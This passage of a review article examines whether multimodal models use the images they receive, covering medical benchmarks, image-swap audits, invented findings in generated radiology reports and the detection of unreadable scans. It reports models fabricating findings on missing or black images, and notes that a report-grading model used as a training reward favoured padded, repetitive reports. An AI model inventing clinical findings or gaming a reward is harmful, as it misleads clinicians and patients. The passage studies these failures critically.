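The difference makes no-image tests hard to compare across studies. The Stanford prompts also named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two benchmarks they checked.

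### What the B-Clean filter removes

B-Clean is their proposed remedy. It runs every model in a comparison without images and deletes each question that at least one of them answered correctly. If $B$ is the benchmark and $B_i$ the set of questions that model $i$ got right without images, the models compete, with images, on

$$B_{\text{clean}} = B \setminus (B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_n)$$

With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the filter deleted about three quarters of each benchmark. Accuracy on the remaining questions was usually much lower:

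| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |

Many of the deleted questions may have been good. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, and the filter would delete that 49%. With more models in the comparison, it would delete even more.

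The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. A question is kept only if every model guessed wrong, so questions whose wording points to a wrong answer are overrepresented. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. This score does not measure the model's true ability to interpret microscope images, and Asadi and colleagues warn that filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models included.

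The result is shaky even as a ranking. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but the new gaps between them are only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested image use by changing the X-ray and keeping the question the same. Their 2,548 yes-or-no questions come from three collections based on the same hospital archive:

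- 452 ask about a finding that is present and that a radiologist has marked with a box.
- 1,400 ask about a finding that is present in 650 cases and absent in 750.
- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately.

Five of the eight systems are multimodal models. Two are language models that receive only the question, and one is a specialist network that receives only the X-ray. The audit goes through these steps:

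1. Each system answers the question with the original X-ray.
2. It answers again with another patient's X-ray that has the *same label*. If the question is about pneumonia and the first patient had it, so did the second, and the correct answer stays the same.
3. For the first two groups of questions, it answers with another patient's X-ray that has the *opposite label*, so the correct answer flips.
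4. For the 452 marked findings, it answers with a black rectangle over the marked region, and then with one of the same size elsewhere.
5. It answers with no X-ray, with random noise, and with a photograph of a cat.

Lotfinia and colleagues define three rates for the swaps, all based on the questions that a system first answered correctly. The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the share of those answers that stay the same after a same-label swap. The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the share that change after an opposite-label swap. The *swap specificity premium* (SSP) measures how much more often answers change when they should than when they shouldn't:

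$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had a UAR of 74.3% and an OFR of 48.4%. The same-label swap therefore changed 25.7% of its correct answers, though none should have changed. Its SSP was 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points. A model that read every image correctly would score 100, and one that gave the same answer whatever the image would score 0.

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy on all questions | Group |
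|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 68.8% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 58.2% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 65.0% | Uses the image |
| Specialist network (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 72.2%* | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 46.6% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.9% | Ignores the image |
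| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55.3% | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% | Ignores the image |

*Without the report sentences, which this network can't read.

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received every X-ray and answered yes every time. Mistral's answers changed about equally often under both swaps, so the changes had little to do with the finding in question. A caveat to both results is that Lotfinia and colleagues ran a compressed version of Mistral and a converted version of LLaVA-Med, and did not check either against the original. The groups stayed the same on 1,380 questions from a second hospital.

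Accuracy alone would have been misleading. The text-only version of MedGemma outscored LLaVA-Med and Mistral on the full set. It answered yes to nearly everything, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding is always present, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4 scored with the X-rays. On the questions that require the X-ray, Gemma-4's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's.

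Models that use the image can still read it poorly. The three multimodal models in the "uses the image" group kept about half of their originally correct answers after the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, which made all of those answers wrong.

### Why a swap tells more than a removal

A removal test largely measures a model's default answer. With noise or the cat in place of the X-ray, the three multimodal models that use X-rays answered "no" to every question about a finding, unless they declined to answer. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, the ones where "no" was right. If every finding in the test had been absent, the same models would have kept all of their correct answers and appeared to ignore the image, whereas they would have kept none and appeared to depend on it completely if every finding had been present.

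A model's default response also depends on how testers remove the image, as it did with black frames in driving. With no image at all, Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers, while Gemma-4 declined every question about a finding.

A swap avoids this problem because the model still receives a real chest X-ray, and a fixed default can't produce a positive SSP. It is still an imperfect test of whether a model uses the finding itself, because Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays only on the label. Patients with the finding may also have more tubes and wires, or more X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. When they kept only the cases in which all the X-rays had the same view, the groups did not change, but SSP for the image-using systems was between 16.1 and 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall.

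The black rectangles test this more directly. Covering the marked region changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma-4's and 17.5% of Qwen3-VL's. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position, changed between 10% and 15%. Hiding the marked region therefore had more effect than hiding another part of the image, but most correct answers stayed the same.

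This doesn't mean that most of the answers were guesses, because pneumonia or fluid can extend beyond the box. Two radiologists who checked 120 of the boxes judged that fewer than half covered the main location of the finding. When the radiologists read X-rays with the region covered, most of their correct answers also stayed the same. The models' confidence didn't help identify which correct answers depended on the marked region, and was on average slightly lower for those that did.

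### When the text and the image disagree

Medical images usually come with a written history, which a model can also use to reach the answer. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with clinical text attached. They then replaced either the X-ray or the text with that of a patient in the opposite class.

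| GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% |
| Text only | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% |
| Original text, opposite X-ray | 82% |
| Original X-ray, opposite text | 18% |

Gemini 3 Pro's results were within a point of these. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that text overrides images in these models, and the figures strongly support this. But the model could get some information from the X-rays, since it scored 67% with them alone. If one source is right 83% of the time and the other 67%, it makes sense to follow the better one when they conflict. The model may therefore be reading X-rays poorly as much as neglecting them. Either would be dangerous in a hospital, because the text can be out of date or belong to another patient.

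Buckley and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, June 2026) found that multimodal models were more accurate on clinical image challenges when the cases included more informative text.

Questions also differ in how easily they can be answered from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from two sets of questions based on medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* set. The researchers then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with images and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for random guessing.

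Familiar answer options explain much of that 37.7%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the level of chance. Its accuracy with images rose to 90.9%, because the image helped to rule out options that didn't fit.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they take as a sign that its visual reasoning is brittle. The result is better evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would have repeated its original answers, 83.3% of which were now wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7%.

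### Radiology examinations with and without images

The Japanese radiology board examination is a useful test because its questions aren't publicly available online, although members of the Japan Radiological Society can download them. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 327 image-based questions, with and without the images.

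| Model | Without images | With images | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 74.6% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3% | 76.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 70.9% | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% | 36 |

The gain from adding images was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.1. The models already scored high without images, so they had little room to improve. As a share of the questions each model had missed without images, the gain was 43% for Gemini 3 Pro, 22% for Claude and 11% for GPT-5.1.

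For the 94 questions from 2025, Miki and colleagues also tested three of the models with images from other questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 correctly with the right images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. The drop to 65 shows that the content of the image mattered, not just its presence. With the right images, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each got 75 questions right. Without any images, GPT-5.1 got 73 and Claude 76, and with the wrong images their totals fell to 69 and 71. These two models gained almost nothing from the right images but answered slightly fewer questions correctly with the wrong ones, so they weren't ignoring the images entirely. The differences are small enough that chance could account for part of them.

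The prompts may have affected how much the images improved scores. Miki and colleagues reused the prompts from an earlier round of the same project, given in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025). In the version without images, the model was told that it would receive only text. GPT-5.1 scored lower in the Stanford tests when it was told that the image was missing, so removing the images without telling the model might have produced higher scores here too, and smaller gains from images.

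The gains from images are recent. In the earlier round, of eight models available by the spring of 2025, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher with images than without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower, with 55% with images and 57% without.

Other recent evidence also suggests that models use the images. Wu (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that adding key images chosen by radiologists to a clinical history raised the scores of all ten models tested, by 20% to 139%. The scores started low, and the averages stayed below 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Because a radiologist had already picked these images, the models didn't have to find the abnormality in a full scan.

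### Is the model or the test at fault?

A high score without images mainly reflects flaws in the test. Case histories contain clues to the answer, question writers leave patterns in the wrong options, and published questions end up in training data. A model that uses these cues may still use the image when it has one. On the Japanese examination, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest without images and also improved the most when they were added.

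These scores also do not show that a model will fail to report a missing image when the prompt allows it to. The Japanese prompts required an answer even when the model was unsure, and the Stanford prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required it to select exactly one option. In Gu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on image-dependent questions when it was not given the images, because it often declined to answer.

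In Phantom-0 and Vohra's test, by contrast, the models could point out that the image was missing. Inventing a description instead is a fault in the model, even if a false statement about an attachment made it more likely. But the rates apply to those prompts and don't show how often models invent diagnoses in ordinary use.

The evidence that some models don't use the images they receive comes from the swaps, and its strength varies by model. It is strong for LLaVA-Med as Lotfinia and colleagues ran it, since no X-ray changed its answer. It is much weaker for GPT-5.1, which had the smallest gain on the Japanese examination. Most of the newest closed models have not been tested with same-label and opposite-label swaps, although the method needs only their answers and a set of labeled images.

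## Do models that write radiology reports invent findings when the image is poor?

Models that write radiology reports still produce them when the image is completely black. In one test, six of seven such models named fewer abnormalities on black images than they usually do on real X-rays, and most of what they invented was normal anatomy. General chatbots asked for a diagnosis, by contrast, describe abnormalities that don't exist, even on clean images. The evidence on poor but still readable X-rays is weak and shows no clear rise in invented disease.

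### How a report can be wrong

A question about pneumonia tells the model what to look for. When it writes a report, the model chooses what to mention, so it can add a problem nobody asked about or leave one out without giving a wrong answer to anything. *GREEN* (2024), which introduced a language model for grading reports, sorts the errors into six types:

- a finding that isn't there
- a missing finding
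- a finding in the wrong place
- the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference report doesn't make
- a missing comparison

Models learn to make comparisons with scans that don't exist from their training data. Radiologists usually have the patient's earlier scans and write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on these reports without the earlier scans learns to copy the phrases. Some invented content falls outside the six types. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), for example, a model called MedVersa made up a statement about communication with a physician.

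### Why word overlap misses an invented pneumothorax

In this example, the patient has no pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). ROUGE-L compares each report below with the reference, "The heart size is normal. There is no pneumothorax."

| Report | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The heart size is normal. There is a pneumothorax." | 8 of 9 | 89% | No |
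| "Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. No evidence of pneumothorax." | 3 of 9 | 33% | Yes |

Three kinds of measure try to avoid this problem. CheXbert reads a report and assigns *finding labels*, marking each of 14 items, such as pneumothorax, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Researchers then compare the labels with those of the reference report:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

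Here $TP$ is the number of findings in both reports, $FP$ the number added and $FN$ the number omitted. RadGraph uses *entity matching*. It extracts medical terms and the relations between them, and it doesn't match "pneumothorax, present" with "pneumothorax, absent". GREEN produces *error counts* by having a language model list the differences. RadFact also uses a language model. It splits both reports into single findings and checks whether each one follows from the other report.

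Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, compared these measures with six radiologists' error counts for 200 reports, four for each of 50 chest X-ray studies. The table shows how often each measure gave the better score to the report with fewer errors. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

| Measure | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% |
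| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% |

The 200 reports came from other patients and were chosen for scoring high on one of four automatic measures, which may make some measures look worse than they would on ordinary reports. Still, RadGraph and RadFact were no better than chance at ranking omissions, so a study that relied on them could miss a model that calls sick patients healthy. GREEN did reasonably well on both kinds of error, but when researchers used it as a training reward, it favored reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition, according to *RadMatch* (2026).

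### Reports from naturally poor X-rays

*Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to sort real chest X-rays from a Boston hospital archive into standard, mildly poor and severely poor, based on exposure data and four automatic quality scores. The test sets had 1,780, 515 and 514 images, respectively. Of the three models, R2GenGPT was built to write reports and the other two are general-purpose.

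| Model | Precision: standard, mild, severe | Recall: standard, mild, severe |
|---|---|---|
| R2GenGPT | 33.7%, 35.3%, 32.0% | 25.4%, 28.8%, 27.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5%, 22.5%, 21.0% | 20.3%, 23.8%, 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.5%, 21.1%, 22.5% | 22.8%, 27.3%, 27.3% |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, reports on severely poor images had about the same share of false findings as reports on standard images, and missed no more, as measured by finding labels. Word overlap did fall, with R2GenGPT's BLEU-4 score dropping from 12.3% to 9.5%, and the researchers describe a severe decline in performance.

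This doesn't show that the models are robust, because the three sets contain different patients. People too ill to stand or hold their breath tend to get the worst X-rays. Tubes, wires and other devices appear in 63% of the reports on severely poor images, compared with 51% for mildly poor ones. Guessing that a finding is present is right more often when the finding is more common, so precision can stay up even if the model gets less information from the image.

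The sorting may also be imprecise. Zhu and colleagues checked it on 100 pairs in which a technician had taken a bad X-ray and then repeated it within 30 minutes. The VLM rated the first image no higher than the second in 99% of the pairs, but giving every image the same grade would have scored 100%. These pairs would be a much better test of the report-writing models, since the patient is the same both times. Zhu and colleagues give an example of such a comparison but no scores for the full set.

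Studies that add synthetic damage could compare reports on the same patient's image with and without it, but they need a suitable measure. In Cui and colleagues' test, caption scores barely changed, but the scores were calculated with BLEU, which did no better than chance in the comparison with radiologists.

### Reports from a black image

*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) proposes a report writer called RadCarve and gives it and six other models an all-black image. The table compares each model's result with its average over 500 real X-rays. The last column shows how many of 12 types of abnormality the report describes as present or possible.

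| Model | Sentences, real → black | Abnormalities, real → black |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 5.5 → 6 | 0.9 → 0 |
| RGRG | 7.8 → 3 | 1.5 → 0 |
| RadCarve | 7.0 → 1 | 1.6 → 0 |
| ChEX | 6.7 → 6 | 2.9 → 1 |
| PriorRG | 3.7 → 3 | 2.2 → 1 |
| CURE | 41.4 → 36 | 4.3 → 3 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 4.6 → 4 | 0.6 → 1 |

The seven reports together mention 21 types of abnormality, 15 of them only as absent. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model, wrote a report of normal length that identified no disease. If the black image had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray, most measures would have detected few errors in that report.

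Given a single black image, some models invented disease. ChEX reported a mildly enlarged heart, and CURE reported a "new" opacity in the left lung that might be pneumonia, which also implies a comparison with an earlier scan that it invented. RadCarve's one-sentence report said that the heart and lungs had changed little since an earlier study. CheXbert extracted no finding labels from that sentence, so a count of finding labels would show no error. The test doesn't measure how often these models invent findings when a scan is only blurred.

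### Why the most common wording takes over

A report model learns by predicting the next word of real reports. When the image says little, the best prediction is whatever usually comes next:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, I) \approx p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

About 90% of the words in CT reports describe normal anatomy, according to *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues, 2026). A model that picks the likeliest wording when it can't see the lungs should therefore report most diseases as absent, even in patients who have them. About 5% of the reports on Zhu and colleagues' severely poor X-rays mention a pneumothorax, so such a model would write that there is none and be wrong for those 5%. It should instead invent findings that are common in its training data. Tubes or other devices appear in 63% of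 these X-rays, so a model trained mostly on X-rays like them might invent a tube.

In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in four models that write reports on chest CT scans, and named it *template collapse*. One of the models, CT-CHAT, gave the same normal report for 28.9% of patients, whereas the radiologists' most repeated report covered 0.8%. The models detected 0% to 9% of the rarest abnormalities and 19% to 30% of the most common.

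These scans were not deliberately damaged, so the image evidence can be too weak for the language model even when the scan is fine. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested three image encoders. The F1 score of a simple classifier on the encoder's output rose from 38.5% with the weakest encoder to 51.2% with the strongest, while the score of a full report model built on the same encoders stayed between 18.4% and 19.3%. The better encoders supplied more evidence of disease, but the language model did not use it.

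Models can also rely more on a patient's earlier report than on the image. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) tested a model that receives the patient's previous report along with new scans. The model's entity-matching score was 38.4% with the right scans and 34.5% with another patient's. Including the previous report raised the score by 12.4 points, about three times the gain from using the right scans instead of another patient's.

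### Telling invented disease from invented normality

Precision alone can't separate the two. Bumgardner and colleagues blinded their CT model on 304 scans by setting its image tokens to zero, replacing them with noise or swapping in another patient's:

| Image tokens | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.8% | 22.2% |
| Zero | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Random noise | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Another patient's | 20.4% | 12.2% |

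The scores don't fit their conclusion, drawn from the fall in precision, that the blinded model reports findings indiscriminately and so invents disease. In the full validation set, each of the 18 findings is present in 19% of scans on average. If the 304 scans are similar, a report that listed all 18 findings for every patient would have a precision of about 19% and an F1 of about 31%, and the model with zeroed tokens scored far below both. It more likely repeated a few findings and never mentioned others, and a finding that is never mentioned usually counts as zero in the average. Counts of added and omitted findings would show which explanation is right.

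Zeroing tokens is also a poor way to simulate a bad scan. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* warns that a model is never trained on zeroed tokens, so its score reflects the unfamiliar input as well as the lost evidence.

A cleaner test would corrupt scans of healthy and sick patients in the same way and score the two groups separately. Researchers could then measure how often the model invents findings in healthy patients and how often it makes sick patients appear normal by omitting real ones.

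### Seven chatbots and models on clean images

The best-known figures on invented findings come from uncorrupted images. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images, each chosen by radiologists because it clearly showed the problem. Each model received every image twice, once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms and once without, and had to name the most likely diagnosis. Two radiologists recorded a hallucination if the response described a finding that wasn't in the image, or got the body part or type of scan wrong.

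| Model | Responses with a hallucination | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 72.8% | 23.3% |
| LLaVA-Med | 73.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78.3% | 19.4% |
| Google Vision AI | 79.2% | 15.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.5% | 8.1% |
| Perplexity AI | 82.8% | 14.7% |
| All | 74.4% | 17.3% |

Nearly all the hallucinations were made-up findings. Only 4.6% of responses mistook the body part or scan type. Adding the patient's details lowered the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. (The paper gives the first figure as 83.5%, but its own count of 1,026 out of 1,260 is 81.4%.)

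These rates don't show the effect of poor images, because there were none to compare with. They also don't apply to full reports. Asking for a diagnosis may make the model more likely to name a disease, as in the tests without images, and a model that picks the wrong disease will probably describe a finding to match. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may not be much better, since *HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucinations in about 71% of responses for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on chest X-rays. It counted them by matching keywords, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these rates.

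### Remedies

Zhu and colleagues trained R2GenGPT so that updates learned from X-rays at some quality levels also had to reduce its errors on X-rays at the others. F1 rose from 29.1% to 32.1% on mildly poor X-rays, but only from 27.5% to 27.7% on severely poor ones.

Two methods aim to keep models from defaulting to normal wording. Bumgardner and colleagues removed normal sentences from the training reports for part of the training, which raised their model's best F1 from 30.4% to 42.7%. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used a classifier to detect findings and a language model to write them up, with similar reports as examples. Recall was 64.6% and precision was 40.5%, compared with 16.4% and 49.3% for CT-CHAT. For every 100 real findings, those averages imply roughly 95 false ones instead of 17. The method mistakes disease for normal anatomy much less often, but it invents more disease. Damaged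 scans could add to these false findings if artifacts trigger the classifier, as they sometimes did in yes-or-no tests.

Giving a model reports from similar patients can help or hurt its performance. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) found that relevant reports raised a model's F1 on chest X-rays from 20.1% to 40.2%, while mismatched ones cut it to 4.3%. The model mostly copied what it was given, and with relevant reports, 95% of its outputs contained an eight-word sequence from those reports that wasn't in the reference report. For 24 of 28 normal X-rays, the search returned at least one abnormal case, because it matched images more by anatomy and how they were taken than by disease. A poor-quality bedside X-ray might therefore bring up reports on other bedside patients, who are often very ill.

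Another approach is to check the finished report against the image. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) describes a separate model that does this for each stated finding, and reports almost perfect agreement (0.997) with checks against the true findings. Schwartz and colleagues' RadRef also looks for omissions. It asks MedGemma whether a finding is present and, separately, whether the chest is free of it, then combines the two probabilities of "yes", $p$ and $a$:

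$$\text{belief} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 - a)$$

A model that answers yes to both questions gets a score near one half, and RadRef gives findings with such scores little weight. This could be useful on poor images, where contradictory answers would show that the checker can't detect the finding either. But both checkers use the same image as the report-writing model, so if blur makes MedGemma confidently label a diseased lung as clear, RadRef will reward a report with the same error.

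## Can models tell when an image is too poor to use?

Models can often identify a defect when asked about it, but they seldom report unprompted that a scan is unreadable. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, models did so for fewer than one in five severely distorted scans. Whether a model declines to answer can depend on where "I don't know" appears in the list of options.

### Naming, volunteering and withholding

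A model can show that it recognizes a bad image by naming the defect when asked, saying the image is unusable when asked about something else, or declining to answer because of the defect. It can do one of these without the others. Declining to answer matters most for safety, because a wrong diagnosis can do harm even if the model could have described the blur.

Doctors call an image *nondiagnostic* if it is too poor to support a medical judgment. Two rates describe how well a model flags such images:

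$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{nondiagnostic images flagged}}{\text{all nondiagnostic images}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{usable images flagged}}{\text{all usable images}}$$

A high detection rate means little by itself, because a model that flags every image detects every bad one. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) showed Ovis, a general-purpose model, 2,930 clean photographs of the back of the eye, and it chose the option to abstain for every one. If a model's warnings are unrelated to image quality, it flags clean and bad images at the same rate, so the gap between the two rates shows how well its warnings separate them.

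### Unreadable scans

Cheng and colleagues made a second set of images with artifacts so strong that nobody could reliably tell healthy from diseased. They sorted the responses by hand into normal, abnormal, poor image quality, and refusals or advice to see a specialist. Only a comment on image quality counted as detection. On average, models flagged 19.4% of the MRI scans, 12.8% of the retinal OCT scans and 11.5% of the chest X-rays, but individual results varied enormously:

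| Images | Model | Flagged as poor |
|---|---|---|
| MRI, noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 94.5% |
| MRI, motion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 82.5% |
| MRI, motion | GPT-4o | 23.0% |
| MRI, rotation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0% |
| OCT, uneven field | MedGemma | 69.0% |
| Eye photographs with real defects | MedGemma | 78.0% |

The zero for rotation is less worrying than it looks, because turning a scan leaves the anatomy intact and a radiologist could turn it back. A model that answers anyway may be right to do so. Treating rotated scans as unreadable probably makes the averages worse than they should be.

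How often a model flagged poor scans depended heavily on the prompt. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of one set of distorted MRI scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt required structured output. (The paper reports the 62.9% for motion in one place and for noise in another, so one label is probably a mistake.) Cheng and colleagues suggest that freer prompts encourage models to focus on the image. A simpler explanation is that the structured prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal", so the model could not report a bad scan without breaking the required format. Adding "unreadable" as a third category would show which explanation is right. It would also be a sensible precaution, because Cheng and colleagues recommend the structured format for screening large populations, where scans may reach the model before anyone has checked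 them.

Cheng and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but their accuracy figures limit how high those rates could be, because they counted any comment on quality as a wrong answer. The October version of Claude got about 65% of clean MRI scans right, so it can't have flagged more than about 35% of them. False alarms may be a serious problem for MedGemma. It was the best at flagging unusable eye photographs, but its specificity fell sharply on photographs that were flawed yet readable. Some of those errors may have been healthy eyes that it rejected for poor quality. The hand-sorted responses, which Cheng and colleagues published, could show whether this happened.

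### Does a driving model notice the fog?

In one of two experiments on whether driving models are aware of corruption, Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell for most models. GPT-4o's fell under 14 of the 15 corruptions, by 4 to 14 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by an average of 19.6 points. Some responses described the image as too damaged to support an answer, as also happened with camera crashes. Xie and colleagues conclude that models are aware of corruption but acknowledge it only when prompted.

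The experiment can't show whether a model notices the corruption or just follows the hint in the question. A model that reads "camera crash" in the question can reply that the camera has crashed without checking the image. The sizes of the drops also suggest that Phi-3.5 was following the hint. It lost between 6.9 and 11.3 points under every corruption except camera crash, including 9.8 for extra brightness and 7.5 for darkness. If it had been judging how much it could see, the drops should have varied more with the damage. A false hint would be a good control, because a model that checks the image should not change its answer when a question about a clear, sunny frame mentions snow.

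The other experiment is better evidence of awareness because the question didn't reveal the answer. Xie and colleagues asked the models to identify the type of corruption or, for camera failures, to count the affected cameras.

| Model | Weather and lighting | External disturbances | Sensor failures | Motion | Transmission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 29.3% | 44.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
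| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.8% | 45.5% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.6% | 15.5% | 24.1% | 79.8% | 15.5% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 21.2% | 21.3% | 9.0% | 22.3% | 17.5% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B was the best of the 12 models at identifying motion corruptions, but it was also one of the models that answered "going ahead" to every perception question, so identifying the blur had no effect on its driving answers. When the question mentioned motion blur, its accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o, which identified only about a third of the motion corruptions, lost 7 points. If the response to the hint reflected awareness of the corruption, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy should have changed more than GPT-4o's.

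These scores cover only corrupted frames, so they don't show how often a model would report fog on a clear day.

### Rating quality from 1 to 5

A hospital could instead ask a model to rate each image and reject those below a cutoff. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested this with 16 open models on MediMeta-C, Imam and colleagues' set of artificially corrupted images. The prompt named the type of image and allowed only a rating from 1 to 5.

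Pixelation lowered the models' average rating by 20.6%, from about 3.3 to 2.6, while brightness changes lowered it by 0.8%. The small effect of brightness isn't necessarily a mistake, since a brighter image can keep all its detail. Checking this would require radiologists' ratings of the same images, but Ouaari and colleagues compare the models' ratings only with each other.

Some results are clearly wrong, however. InternVL-14B rated one set of mammograms 31.4% *higher* after a program added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model mistook the noise for clinical features. This is plausible because the calcifications radiologists look for in mammograms appear as tiny white specks.

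Each model would also need its own cutoff. On clean images, average ratings ranged from 1.5 for a LLaVA model to 4.0 for MedGemma-27B. With an average of 1.5, at least 70% of the LLaVA model's ratings must have been below 3, so a cutoff of 3 would reject most of the clean images.

The models were also sensitive to irrelevant text. When the prompt said that a clean image came from a "world class medical institution", ratings rose by an average of 17.2%. Mentioning an old device lowered them by 14.7%, nearly three quarters of the effect of pixelating the image. Adding any extra sentence may account for part of these changes. InternVL-8B's ratings of one mammogram set rose by an average of 95.6% across all the added notes, even though some were unflattering, such as those about a medical student and an old device. A neutral note would therefore have been a better baseline than no note. Either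 effect would be a problem in practice, because scan files usually include details of the hospital and the machine.

### MedQ-Bench and dedicated quality networks

MedQ-Bench compares models with people on questions about image quality. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,600 multiple-choice questions about MRI, CT, endoscopy, tissue and eye images. Some ask whether the image has a defect, some which defect it has, and others how severe the defect is. The experts in the table are imaging technicians and people with doctorates in medical imaging.

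| | All questions | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 64.4% |
| Non-experts | 62.5% | 67.5% |
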